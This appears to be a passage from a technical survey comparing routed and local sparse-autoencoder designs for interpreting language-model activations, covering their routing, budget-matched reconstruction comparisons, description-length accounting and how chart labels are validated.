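Suppose K = 3 and two experts are open, one with scores of 9, 7 and 2 and the other with 5, 1 and 0.5. The shared TopK keeps 9, 7 and 5, so the first expert contributes two features and the second contributes one. A common feature can now be stored in one expert that opens alongside more specialized ones. However, TopK ranks the scores before the router's probabilities are applied. If the second expert's probability were only 0.05, its feature would take one of the three places but add almost nothing to the reconstruction.

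Using more experts per activation doesn't have to increase the encoder's computation if each expert is smaller. The Scale SAEs in the main comparison had 24,576 features and used 2 of 64 experts, 4 of 128 or 8 of 256, so the encoder always scored 768 features per activation. But the router's computation grows with the total number of experts, and with 256 it needs a third as many multiplications as the encoder.

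The second change, feature scaling, is meant to stop an expert's features from resembling each other. It splits each row of an expert's encoder matrix into the average of all the rows and the row's deviation from that average, and enlarges the deviation:

$$\widehat{W}_i = \overline{W}_i + (1 + \omega)(W_i - \overline{W}_i)$$

For example, the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their average is (2, 2), so with ω = 0.5 they become (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5), and their similarity falls to 0.28. ω is learned during training, and its learned values were consistently positive and larger when more experts were active.

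Feature scaling can only help by changing how training proceeds, because ordinary training with ω = 0 could reach the same encoder matrix. Any benefit probably comes from the differences between features changing faster. The benefit was clearest with 16 experts open, where performance without scaling dropped sharply at some sparsity levels.

In the tests on layer 8 of GPT-2, training with one active expert was unstable and gave high errors. Using two fixed most of the problem, and using more added little. Fedus and colleagues, by contrast, found that their language models did at least as well with one expert as with two. An SAE may be more sensitive because it must reconstruct the activation from the active expert alone, but no experiment has yet isolated the cause.

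Routes are harder to describe when several experts are active at once. Choosing 8 of 64 experts allows 4.4 billion combinations, so the router no longer divides the space into a few regions. *Beyond Redundancy* places the design between a single-expert SAE and a standard one. In its example, the word "apples" appears in a sentence about fruit. Expert 0 contributed both grammatical features, for plural and countable nouns, and botanical ones, for plants and fruits. Expert 61 contributed a feature for words ending in "s". Expert 50 still contributed duplicates, two features for the company Apple, and a feature from expert 53 had no clear meaning.

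### Using a language model's own router

If the language model is itself a mixture of experts, it already has a router. NR-SAE, by Bistras and Johnson, uses that router without changing it. In their study of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, each of the 128 expert networks has its own dictionary of 512 features. When expert network 76 runs, dictionary 76 opens and keeps up to four features:

$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_i\,y_i + b_i)\big)$$

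Here y_i is the output of expert network i, and the formula omits centring. Because eight networks run for each token, NR-SAE scores 4,096 of its 65,536 features and keeps at most 32. A second version, a transcoder, predicts each selected network's output from the input that all the expert networks share.

The loss is the squared error of the outputs, weighted by the language model's router and divided by the error of always predicting their mean:

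$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum \lVert g_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i) \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g_i\,(y_i - \bar{y}) \rVert^2}$$

The router weight g_i determines how much an error counts, whereas in a Switch SAE it would scale the dictionary's output. The routing is fixed before training starts, so it can't collapse during training and there is no balancing loss. With 10 million training tokens, each dictionary receives 625,000 outputs on average, but the dictionaries of rarely used networks receive fewer.

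All 128 dictionaries share the mean ȳ, so they are not charts with separate centroids. Each still has some geometry of its own, because its expert network can write only to a subspace of at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions. The route also has a definite meaning that a learned router's choice lacks, since it records which part of the language model ran, though it may still be hard to explain why that part ran.

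The method applies less widely than a Switch SAE because it needs a mixture-of-experts model, and it describes the outputs of individual networks at a layer instead of the whole activation x. Bistras and Johnson have not compared the language model's router with one trained for the same dictionaries, so the only advantage of using the language model's router may be that it needs no extra training.

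### Parent features that open child dictionaries

A hierarchical SAE uses its own features for routing instead of a separate router. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. In their account, a category such as "dog" has a direction for whether the concept is present and a low-dimensional subspace for the kind of dog. The activation for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus a correction within that subspace.

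Their H-SAE has an ordinary TopK dictionary of parent features. Each parent has a small child dictionary, which opens only when the parent is active and keeps one child feature:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in S} \Big( z_j\,d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\,x) \Big)$$

S is the set of active parents, and parent j has score z_j and direction d_j. The matrix V_j maps the activation to a space of only four or eight dimensions, where the child dictionary operates, and U_j maps the result back. One learned parent was about marriage, with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

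With 16,384 parents, 16 children each and 32 active parents, the child dictionaries add less than 2% to the multiplications for Gemma-2-2B. They add much more to memory use, because the projections and child dictionaries contain about 304 million parameters, four times as many as the parent dictionary. The routed SAE also uses up to 64 features per activation (32 parents and 32 children), which matters when comparing it with an SAE at L0 = 32.

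The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction plus a tenth of the error when reconstructing from the parents alone. Without the second term, the parents could act only as switches and represent nothing useful themselves. Another penalty discourages each parent's encoder from responding to the directions of other parents. Muchane and colleagues added this penalty to reduce redundancy, but are unsure whether it does. It kept the share of dead features, those inactive for a million tokens, well under 1%.

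The H-SAE is the routed design closest to an atlas. The parent's direction acts partly as a centroid, the child's subspace provides local coordinates, and a reader can see from the parent's label why the child dictionary opened. Muchane and colleagues likewise contrast it with the Switch SAE, whose experts were not designed to group related features. But an H-SAE opens 32 child dictionaries at once and adds their outputs, so its regions can overlap. It could therefore describe a recipe that is also a legal document without a separate chart for that combination.

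Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the features of a single dictionary in a tree of two or four levels. A child can be active only if its parent is, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert^2$$

where x̂_t is the contribution of level t. Children keep their directions in the full activation space, so a Tree SAE is still a global dictionary, with extra rules about which features may be active together.

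During training, the algorithm moves any child that has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, because a fixed tree would leave many children attached to parents that are rarely active. It measures how much error accumulates while each parent is active and assigns the next child to the parent with the most error per child. For example, if two parents have accumulated errors of 100 and 30, and four children need parents, the first parent gets three and the second gets one.

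Allowing a child feature to be active only when its parent is active doesn't ensure that the two are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found a parent feature for time words, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the political feature looked like its child based on activity alone. They therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to align with the direction that a linear classifier estimates for the child's concept. Some pairs in the trained tree still fail this test.

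In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead jointly train a series of SAEs and the parent-child links between them. Choosing between such designs is difficult because researchers have not agreed on what criteria a meaningful hierarchy should satisfy (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*).

The main choices in the five designs are as follows:

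| Design | What does the routing | What opens for each activation | What the parts share | How it keeps parts in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE | a trained router | one expert | one offset b | balancing loss |
| Scale SAE | a trained router | usually 2 to 8 experts | one TopK across open experts | balancing loss |
| NR-SAE | the language model's router | 8 of 128 dictionaries | one mean for all outputs | nothing, since the routing is fixed |
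| H-SAE | the scores of parent features | one child dictionary per active parent | the parent dictionary | penalty on overlap between parents |
| Tree SAE | active parent features | the children of active parents | one dictionary in the full space | moving dead children, plus a loss that revives dead features |

### Signs of failure

Dead experts are the easiest failure to detect. The researcher records the fraction of held-out activations that each expert receives and converts these fractions into an effective number of experts:

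$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i f_i \ln f_i\Big)$$

This equals N when all experts are used equally. For the four experts that received 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 2.6. If the number falls early in training, a larger α or some noise in the router's scores may help. Forcing balance would be a mistake if one expert receives most of the inputs because the data contain one dominant regime, so it helps to check what that expert receives before trying either change.

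Many of an expert's features can also be dead even when the expert is in use. In hierarchical models this happens when parents are rarely active, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their Tree SAE has more dead features than other SAEs, even with reallocation. They suspect that a better allocation rule cannot fix this and suggest replacing the strict on-off rule with a gradual one.

Unstable training causes sudden jumps in the reconstruction error or large differences between runs with different random seeds. A more direct test is to send the same few thousand activations through the router at successive checkpoints and count how many change experts. If many still switch late in training, each expert's training data keeps changing. Using two experts per activation is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Low numerical precision is another possible cause. When Fedus and colleagues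 trained a language model entirely in a 16-bit format, training diverged, but computing only the router in 32 bits made it stable with almost no loss of speed.

Experts that learn the same features are harder to notice, because the reconstruction error can still be acceptable and the load perfectly balanced across experts. One clue is whether a narrow kind of text goes mostly to a few experts, as it should if they have specialized. *Beyond Redundancy* tested this with 1,500 past-tense verbs. With one expert active at a time, the verbs were spread evenly over the experts, but with several active, most of the verbs went to a small subset. This test can miss duplicates, since two experts may receive different text and still learn the same feature for commas. Finding those duplicates requires comparing the experts' features directly.

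## Measuring reconstruction under a fair budget

Any of these models can lower its reconstruction error by storing more directions, using more of them on each activation or training for longer. In the experiments of *Structuring Sparsity* on the vision model DINOv3, R² rose steadily as dictionaries got wider, as more parts became active and as each part gained dimensions, so reconstruction alone could not rank the models. A fair comparison has to hold something equal, usually training compute, the number of stored directions, the number of values that describe one activation, or the number of bits those values take up. This choice affects how large a local model's advantage is, and sometimes whether it has one.

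### What a mixture stores and what it uses

These budgets differ widely in the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues. A chart of rank 10 has one centroid and ten loadings, so 8,000 charts store 88,000 vectors and 32,000 charts store 352,000. Shafran and colleagues compare these mixtures with public SAEs that have about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language model | Dictionary | Stored vectors | Stored numbers | Multiplications to encode one activation |
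|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE | 65,536 | 302 million | 151 million |
| | MFA, 8,000 charts | 88,000 | 203 million | 203 million |
| | MFA, 32,000 charts | 352,000 | 811 million | 811 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAE | 131,072 | 1,074 million | 537 million |
| | MFA, 8,000 charts | 88,000 | 360 million | 360 million |
| | MFA, 32,000 charts | 352,000 | 1,442 million | 1,442 million |

An SAE stores two vectors for each feature, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, but the "Stored vectors" column counts only the decoder's. An MFA uses the same loadings to calculate its coordinates and to decode. For Gemma, the mixture with 8,000 charts therefore stores more directions than the SAE but a third fewer numbers.

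An MFA gives a much shorter description of a single activation than an SAE does. One chart usually has nearly all the responsibility, so a chart index and ten coordinates are enough, however many charts there are. An SAE with 50 active features needs 50 strengths and the indices of those features. L0 ignores the indices, so it counts a feature chosen from 65,536 the same as a coordinate that every activation in the chart has.

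### Description length as a common measure

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. They imagine a sender who transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, the active features and their strengths. The description length is the number of bits the receiver needs to rebuild the activations within a fixed tolerance. If each strength takes B bits and the dictionary has m features, an upper bound on an SAE's cost per activation, leaving out the decoder, is

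$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength. It needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, the lowest possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ m. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs.

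The corresponding count for an atlas that uses one chart at a time is

$$\log_2 K + R\,B$$

Local coordinates can be negative, so each needs 8 bits, while an SAE feature's strength needs 7. The mixture with 32,000 charts uses 95 bits, 15 for the chart index and 80 for the coordinates. The mixture with 8,000 charts uses 93. The Gemma SAE uses 16 bits for each active feature's index and 7 for its strength, so 95 bits can encode only about four active features.

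A short description is worth little if the reconstruction is poor. *Structuring Sparsity* deals with this by adding up four costs for each activation:

$$\text{total} = \text{choice of parts} + \text{their coordinates} + \text{correction of the remaining error} + \frac{\text{dictionary}}{N}$$

The third term is the number of bits needed to correct the reconstruction until it is within the tolerance. The last term is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, divided by the number of activations, N. By this measure, dictionaries of small subspaces described DINOv3 activations in fewer bits than SAEs did, and subspaces of two to four dimensions did best. A major reason is that one index selects a whole subspace, whereas an SAE would need a separate index for each direction. An atlas has the same advantage, though the models in that test could add several subspaces together.

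Researchers disagree about whether to count the dictionary in the budget. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves it out as shared infrastructure, and Ayonrinde and colleagues note that its share becomes negligible with enough data. But leaving it out can hide the main weakness of an atlas. In the earlier example, ten concepts are each independently present on half of all tokens. A global dictionary and an atlas with one chart for each combination both need 10 bits per activation, but the global dictionary stores ten directions while the atlas stores 1,024 centroids. Only the dictionary term includes that difference.

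The term can be large. At 8 bits per number, the 32,000-chart mixture for Gemma adds 65 bits to each of 100 million activations, compared with 12 bits for the SAE's decoder.

### Switch SAE: ahead at equal compute, behind at equal width

Mudide and colleagues tested the Switch SAE under two budgets, on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. To match compute, they gave each of two, four or eight experts 24,576 features, as many as the whole TopK SAE had. Each activation passed through only one expert, so the compute per activation stayed about the same while the total number of features rose to up to 196,608. These Switch SAEs had lower error and higher loss recovered than TopK SAEs for L0 between 8 and 128. In separate runs with L0 fixed at 32, Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the training compute to match a TopK SAE's error.

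In the width-matched comparison, each Switch SAE divided 24,576 features among 16 to 128 experts. The Switch SAEs were now consistently worse than the TopK SAE on both measures, though mostly better than two older types of SAE. They also used up to 128 times less computation per activation. The gap to TopK at equal width narrowed as the dictionaries grew, but did not close.

Mudide and colleagues also compared the two designs at three places in each of four layers, with eight experts, equal widths and an L0 of 64. The three places were the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds those two outputs. Each cell gives TopK first, then Switch.

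| GPT-2 layer | Measure | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Variance explained | 0.999 / 0.998 | 0.919 / 0.884 | 0.999 / 0.998 |
| | Loss recovered | 0.997 / 0.996 | 0.997 / 0.968 | 0.888 / 0.701 |
| 4 | Variance explained | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.849 / 0.805 | 0.877 / 0.819 |
| | Loss recovered | 0.996 / 0.995 | 0.925 / 0.883 | 0.853 / 0.777 |
| 8 | Variance explained | 0.989 / 0.987 | 0.846 / 0.803 | 0.782 / 0.733 |
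| | Loss recovered | 0.994 / 0.993 | 0.938 / 0.848 | 0.868 / 0.801 |
| 10 | Variance explained | 0.973 / 0.970 | 0.892 / 0.863 | 0.855 / 0.828 |
| | Loss recovered | 0.982 / 0.977 | 0.942 / 0.883 | 0.859 / 0.812 |

On the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.961 and 0.955 for variance explained and 0.991 and 0.989 for loss recovered.

Mudide and colleagues conclude that, at equal width, the Switch SAE loses very little performance on the residual stream and much more on the other two. The difference is clear in loss recovered but less clear in variance explained. At layer 8, unexplained variance rises by about a fifth on both the residual stream (from 0.011 to 0.013) and the MLP outputs (from 0.218 to 0.267). The residual stream looks better partly because both models explain nearly all of its variance.

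The MLP outputs of layer 2 show why a comparison needs both variance explained and loss recovered. The two SAEs explain 99.9% and 99.8% of the variance, but their loss recovered is 0.888 and 0.701. A few very large entries may account for most of the variance, in which case a model could reconstruct those entries well and still miss much of what GPT-2 uses for its predictions.

### Scale SAE and its narrow baselines

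*Beyond Redundancy* reports larger gains for the Scale SAE, which opens several experts at once. The experiments used the same layer of GPT-2 and matched compute by counting the features that each model scores per activation:

| Model | Features stored | Features scored per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Scale SAE, 2 of 64, 4 of 128 or 8 of 256 experts | 24,576 | 768 |
| Switch SAE, 1 of 32 experts | 24,576 | 768 |
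| TopK and Gated SAEs | 768 | 768 |

The Scale SAE had the lowest error at every L0. Its error was 37% lower than that of the next-best baseline at an L0 of 32, 42% lower at 64 and 43% lower at 128. The abstract gives a smaller reduction of 24% relative to earlier routed SAEs, perhaps because that figure covers lower values of L0, where the gains were smaller.

The single-dictionary baselines are unusually weak because they have only 768 features, the same as the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations. A more usual width is 24,576. The comparison shows that, for roughly the same compute, storing 32 times as many features and routing between them reduces the error. It doesn't show that a Scale SAE reconstructs better than an ordinary SAE of the usual width, because the experiment didn't include a TopK SAE with 24,576 features.

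Compute isn't exactly equal either, because the compute estimate leaves out the router. Mudide and colleagues estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per activation. By that formula, the router adds about 4% to the Scale SAE's compute with 64 experts and 17% with 256.

The advantage also shrank when measured by loss recovered, which reflects the effect on the language model's predictions more directly. On biomedical questions, a kind of text the SAEs had not trained on, the Scale SAE's loss recovered was close to that of the 768-feature TopK SAE. It was slightly lower when L0 was 4 or less and higher when L0 was 8 or more. Feature scaling, the method's second change, lowered the error by 10.9% on average when 16 experts were open.

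### Why the Switch SAE results disagree

*Beyond Redundancy* also reports that the Switch SAE did not beat TopK at equal compute, although Mudide and colleagues had found that it did. Mudide and colleagues used two to eight experts with 24,576 features each, while *Beyond Redundancy* used 32 experts with 768 each. An expert that narrow must devote a larger share of its features to what all kinds of text have in common. It also learns from only about one activation in 32, compared with at least one in eight in the earlier experiments.

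Narrow experts can explain why a gain is smaller, but they probably don't explain why there is no gain at all. In both comparisons, each expert was as wide as the whole TopK dictionary. Every expert in a Switch SAE could in principle contain a copy of that dictionary, and with router probabilities close to 1, the SAE would reconstruct equally well. If it does worse, training has failed to find a solution the model can represent.

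Mudide and colleagues also trained a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 features each in their equal-width tests. It did only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 features, so it should have easily beaten one with 768. This points to a difference in training between the two papers. *Beyond Redundancy* describes training with one open expert as unstable. Mudide and colleagues also multiply the balancing loss by the dimension d, which *Beyond Redundancy* does not, but they found that the error was not very sensitive to the loss's weight. A direct test would train both expert widths with the same code and compare each with TopK SAEs of 768 and 24,576 features.

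### The MFA figures and the text around them

Shafran and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of their mixtures, the SAEs and the K-means baseline on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. Here MSE is the squared error averaged over both the activations and the entries of each activation.

| Language model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 charts | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 1,000 centroids | K-means, 8,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
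|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

In the figures from Shafran and colleagues, the MFA has lower error than the SAE in four of the twelve comparisons. These are layer 8 of Llama with every number of charts, and layer 18 of Gemma with 32,000 charts. Shafran and colleagues nevertheless write that SAEs have the lower error in all settings, and they attribute this to the SAE's freedom to choose a different combination of features for each activation.

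The Llama figures for layer 8 are hard to believe. A list of 1,000 centroids, with no directions, has less than a third of the error of an SAE with 131,000 features, while at layer 22 a list of the same size has more than twice the SAE's error. One possible cause is a mistake in scaling the activations before they entered the SAE. Another is a small number of extremely large activations, such as those at the first token of a text, which K-means can cover with a separate centroid but which may have been missing from the SAE's training data. Dividing the errors by the variance of the activations, and recalculating them without the first few tokens, would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the layer 8 figures are not evidence that MFAs reconstruct better.

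Without it, the SAE has the lower error in eight of nine comparisons. The exception is at layer 18 of Gemma, where the mixture's error is 2.6% lower. That difference is larger than the sampling error, but the mixture stores more than five times as many vectors as the SAE. The mixture with 8,000 charts has an error 1.8% above the SAE's and stores a third fewer numbers.

Counting bits can change the ranking again. At layer 6 of Gemma, the largest mixture has an error of 0.800 and the SAE has 0.592. A sender could close that gap by transmitting a correction. For Gaussian errors spread evenly over d entries, which is the most expensive case, the correction takes

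$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{0.800}{0.592} \approx 500 \text{ bits}$$

Including the 95 bits for the index and coordinates, the mixture needs at most about 595 bits to match the SAE. The SAE reaches that total with about 26 active features, or 28 if both totals include the dictionary. If the SAE uses more features than that, the mixture gives the shorter description despite its higher error. At layer 18, the mixture with 8,000 charts needs about 30 extra bits to match the SAE, for a total of 123. An SAE with six active features needs more bits than that by the same formula. The published table of errors does not list the L0 of the SAEs, so these break-even points don't establish which method gives the shorter description.

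The comparison is still not controlled, because the mixtures and the SAEs were trained separately on different amounts of data. Shafran and colleagues also measured reconstruction only by squared error. Wikipedia doesn't test the mixtures on unfamiliar text, because they were trained on The Pile, which includes Wikipedia.

### The four layouts in the NR-SAE experiment

Bistras and Johnson match budgets most carefully, in their study of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. NR-SAE uses the dictionaries of the eight expert networks that the language model's router has selected, and keeps up to 32 features per token. To test whether the expert's identity helps, they trained three controls with the same limit that assign the expert outputs to dictionaries differently. Two of the controls use only the output's position in the router's ranking, from the most heavily weighted expert to the eighth. The last two columns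 give the variance explained when a model reconstructs the expert outputs and when it predicts them from the experts' shared input.

| Layout | What selects the dictionary | Dictionaries × features | Features scored per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | the expert | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide control | position in the ranking | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
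| Narrow control | position in the ranking | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled control | the expert, re-paired at random for each sequence | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The wide control has the same number of parameters as NR-SAE and chooses from 16 times as many features, so NR-SAE's lead of 0.038 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.040) cannot come from its size. The narrow control scores as many features per token as NR-SAE but stores far fewer, which tests whether NR-SAE does better only because it chooses from fewer features. The shuffled control has the same architecture as NR-SAE but breaks the lasting link between an expert and its dictionary. Its low prediction score is partly a result of this design, because all eight experts receive the same input and a shuffled dictionary has no information about which expert's output it should predict.

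The layouts need different numbers of bits to specify which features are active. NR-SAE needs about 40 bits to specify which eight of 128 experts ran, and another 251 to specify which four of 512 features are active in each of their dictionaries. The wide control needs 379 bits to specify its features, so NR-SAE beats it with fewer bits. The narrow control needs only 251, so NR-SAE leads it by 0.061 but uses about 40 more bits per token.

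The gap between NR-SAE and the wide control grew from 0.027 after 2 million tokens to 0.038 after 10 million, so the control showed no sign of catching up within the run. But the run was short, with only 611 updates, and all layouts shared one learning-rate schedule. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that the wide control might do better with its own tuning or more training. They had also consulted the evaluation text while developing the method.

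Bistras and Johnson tested one layer out of thirty and did not measure loss recovered or train an ordinary SAE on the combined output of the experts. The results therefore show that expert identity is a good way to divide a dictionary at that layer, but not that a divided dictionary beats a global one. They also did not run a simpler baseline, which would keep the four largest contributions from each expert's own neurons.

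### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. **Use the same activations.** Train every model on the same layer, documents and number of tokens, with the same scaling, and hold out whole documents. Tune the learning rate separately for each type of model and repeat each run with several seeds.

2. **Vary the budgets.** For a mixture with 32,000 charts of rank 10, useful comparisons are TopK SAEs with an L0 of 4, which takes about as many bits, an L0 of 11, which is the same number of active parts, and an L0 of 50 or more, as in ordinary use. The mixture should also get a chance at the larger budget. With 2,500 charts of rank 140, it would store about as many vectors as before and use about as many bits as the Gemma SAE with 50 active features.

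3. **Include simple baselines.** The mean activation, K-means and a single factor analyzer will expose errors like the one that probably affects layer 8 of Llama. A routed SAE needs two TopK baselines, one with equal training compute and one with equal width.

4. **Record every cost.** The count should include the router, the centroids, the encoder and the decoder, along with the measured training time.

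5. **Choose the tolerance from the task.** *Structuring Sparsity* degraded DINOv3's activations step by step and measured when performance suffered. Image classification was almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8, but estimating depth needed about 0.9. For a language model, the researcher can degrade the activations in the same way and set the tolerance at the largest error that leaves next-token prediction nearly unchanged.

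6. **Measure the bits at that tolerance.** Ayonrinde and colleagues round the active strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, then calculate the entropy of the rounded values. On images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per strength were enough. The same calculation for an atlas should use the observed frequencies of the charts, since common charts can have shorter codes. The result should appear both with and without the cost of the dictionary.

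7. **Run the language model on the reconstructions.** Loss recovered makes small differences hard to see on the residual stream, so the researcher should also report the increase in loss itself. Replacing only the activations that one chart or expert handles will show whether a good average hides a region with bad reconstructions.

8. **Repeat the test on unfamiliar text.** The text should come from a source that none of the models trained on, such as chatbot conversations for a mixture fitted to The Pile. In *Beyond Redundancy*, the Switch SAE fell further behind on biomedical questions than on ordinary web text, especially at an L0 of 32 or more. For an MFA, the researcher should report the error separately for activations with a low density.

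## Labelling a chart and testing the label by intervention

Reconstruction error doesn't show what a chart represents, so a researcher who wants to explain anything with a mixture has to name its charts and then check the names, first on new text and then by changing activations and observing how the language model responds. For mixtures of factor analyzers, most of the evidence on both steps comes from Shafran and colleagues.

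### Naming a region

To name chart k, Shafran and colleagues collect 25 passages whose activations have a high density under that chart, p(x | k). They give these to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with the relevant tokens marked and a score from 0 to 1 for how well each passage fits. The model describes the common pattern in one sentence and classifies the chart as narrow if the passages share a token or a fixed phrase, or broad if they cover several varieties of one theme.

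Choosing passages by density instead of responsibility keeps outliers from influencing the label, but the label then describes only the core of the region. The mixture still assigns outliers, such as (20, 0) in the earlier worked example, to the chart. A researcher should therefore look at a random sample of everything the mixture assigns to the chart before reading chart assignments as explanations.

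The annotators could also answer that a chart had no pattern, but GPT-5-mini and the humans rarely did. That is reassuring only if they would recognise a chart without a pattern. To test this, a researcher could mix in fake charts, each made of 25 passages from unrelated regions, and count how often the annotators report a pattern in them.

Two charts from Llama-3.1-8B show the difference between broad and narrow. The table lists some of the tokens that became more likely when Shafran and colleagues moved an activation towards a chart's centroid or added one of its loadings.

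| Intervention | Broad chart: film genres | Narrow chart: the token "National" |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | thriller, horror, sitcom, romance | Association, Institute, Museum |
| Loading 1 | fantasy, tale, RPG | Register, Historic |
| Loading 2 | sitcom, television, series | League, Football, Hockey |
| Loading 3 | detective, espionage, spy | Commission, Committee, Congress |

A narrow chart can reveal more than the word it is centred on. The loadings of the "National" chart separate sports leagues from government bodies, and those of a "developing" chart in Gemma-2-2B separate symptoms, countries and drugs. Shafran and colleagues present these examples as qualitative evidence. They also note that adding a loading to an activation outside the chart often still promotes the loading's subtheme. If that holds generally, some of these directions aren't local, and a global dictionary could store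 each one once.

Three people classified 29 charts as broad or narrow and agreed with each other, and with GPT-5-mini, on every one. The instructions make this fairly easy, since a set of passages that all have the same token marked counts as narrow. Agreement on whether a chart is broad or narrow also doesn't show that the one-sentence descriptions are right.

### Reading the local coordinates

Shafran and colleagues labelled the loadings similarly. For each loading, they took the 12 passages with the largest coordinates and the 12 with the smallest, and labelled the two ends separately because the sign of a loading is arbitrary. They called a pattern semantic if a paraphrase would preserve it, as with a topic, and syntactic if it depended on form, such as capital letters or an opening quotation mark. Loadings were more often syntactic in narrow charts and more often semantic in broad ones.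 The share of semantic loadings rose in larger mixtures.

People found this task much harder. On 58 loadings, the average Cohen's kappa between human annotators was 0.29. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If both categories were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people agreed on about 65% of the loadings. GPT-5-mini had an average kappa of 0.44 with the humans, or 72% agreement under the same assumption. Shafran and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that the model can replace a human annotator. Because the humans agree so little with each other, matching them is a low standard, and the proportions of semantic and syntactic loadings are uncertain.

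Part of the difficulty may be that the axes within a chart's subspace are arbitrary, so a single loading has no fixed meaning. After a second training run, one axis might mix sports leagues with government bodies. Distances between local coordinates don't have this problem. If the loadings change from W to WQ, where Q is a rotation, the coordinates change from ẑ to Qᵀẑ, and

$$\lVert Q^\top \hat z - Q^\top \hat z' \rVert = \lVert \hat z - \hat z' \rVert$$

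An activation therefore has the same neighbours whichever axes training produces, so Shafran and colleagues interpret its overall position in the chart. They retrieve its 10 nearest neighbours in the chart's local coordinates and the 10 points farthest from it. They count the position as interpretable if the activation shares a clear concept with its neighbours and that concept is absent, or much weaker, among the far points.

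The farthest points make an easy contrast, since they are extremes and may include outliers. Ten random activations from the same chart would be a stricter comparison. The neighbours should also come from different documents, because otherwise the apparent concept may only reflect a shared source.

### The interpretability fraction

To compare charts with SAE features, Shafran and colleagues measured how much of a reconstruction consists of interpretable parts. They write the reconstruction as a sum of vectors v_i. For an MFA there are two, the centroid μ_k and the local offset W_kẑ_k, and for an SAE there is one for each active feature. If I is the set of parts judged interpretable, the interpretability fraction is

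$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

MFA averaged 0.96 and SAEs averaged 0.29, each on 50 activations from The Pile. This gap overstates the advantage of charts for several reasons.

SAE features and MFA local offsets were judged interpretable by different criteria. An SAE feature counts as interpretable if its existing description in the public database Neuronpedia relates to the token and its context. A language model judged this, with a kappa of 0.61 against human annotators. An MFA's local offset needs no existing description and counts as interpretable if human annotators see a concept shared by the activation and its neighbours. This criterion is easier to meet because finding a pattern in examples is easier than predicting it beforehand.

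The weighting also gives more credit for long vectors, and a centroid is usually long because it includes the mean of all activations. If a centroid has length 100 and the local offset has length 30, a correct label for the centroid alone gives a fraction of 0.77. Suppose the mean of all activations has length 95 and the centroid differs from it in a perpendicular direction. The part specific to this chart then has a length of only about 31, and the same label would give 0.51 with the mean removed. An SAE stores most of the mean in its offset b, which the formula leaves out, so subtracting the overall mean from every centroid would make the comparison between the two methods fairer.

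For SAEs, the weighting gives weak features a large share of the total. Take an SAE with one interpretable feature of strength 10 and 40 uninterpretable features of strength 1, all perpendicular to each other. Its interpretability fraction is 10/50, or 0.2, although the interpretable feature accounts for 71% of the squared length of the reconstruction. Also reporting the fraction computed with squared lengths would show how much of the gap comes from many small features.

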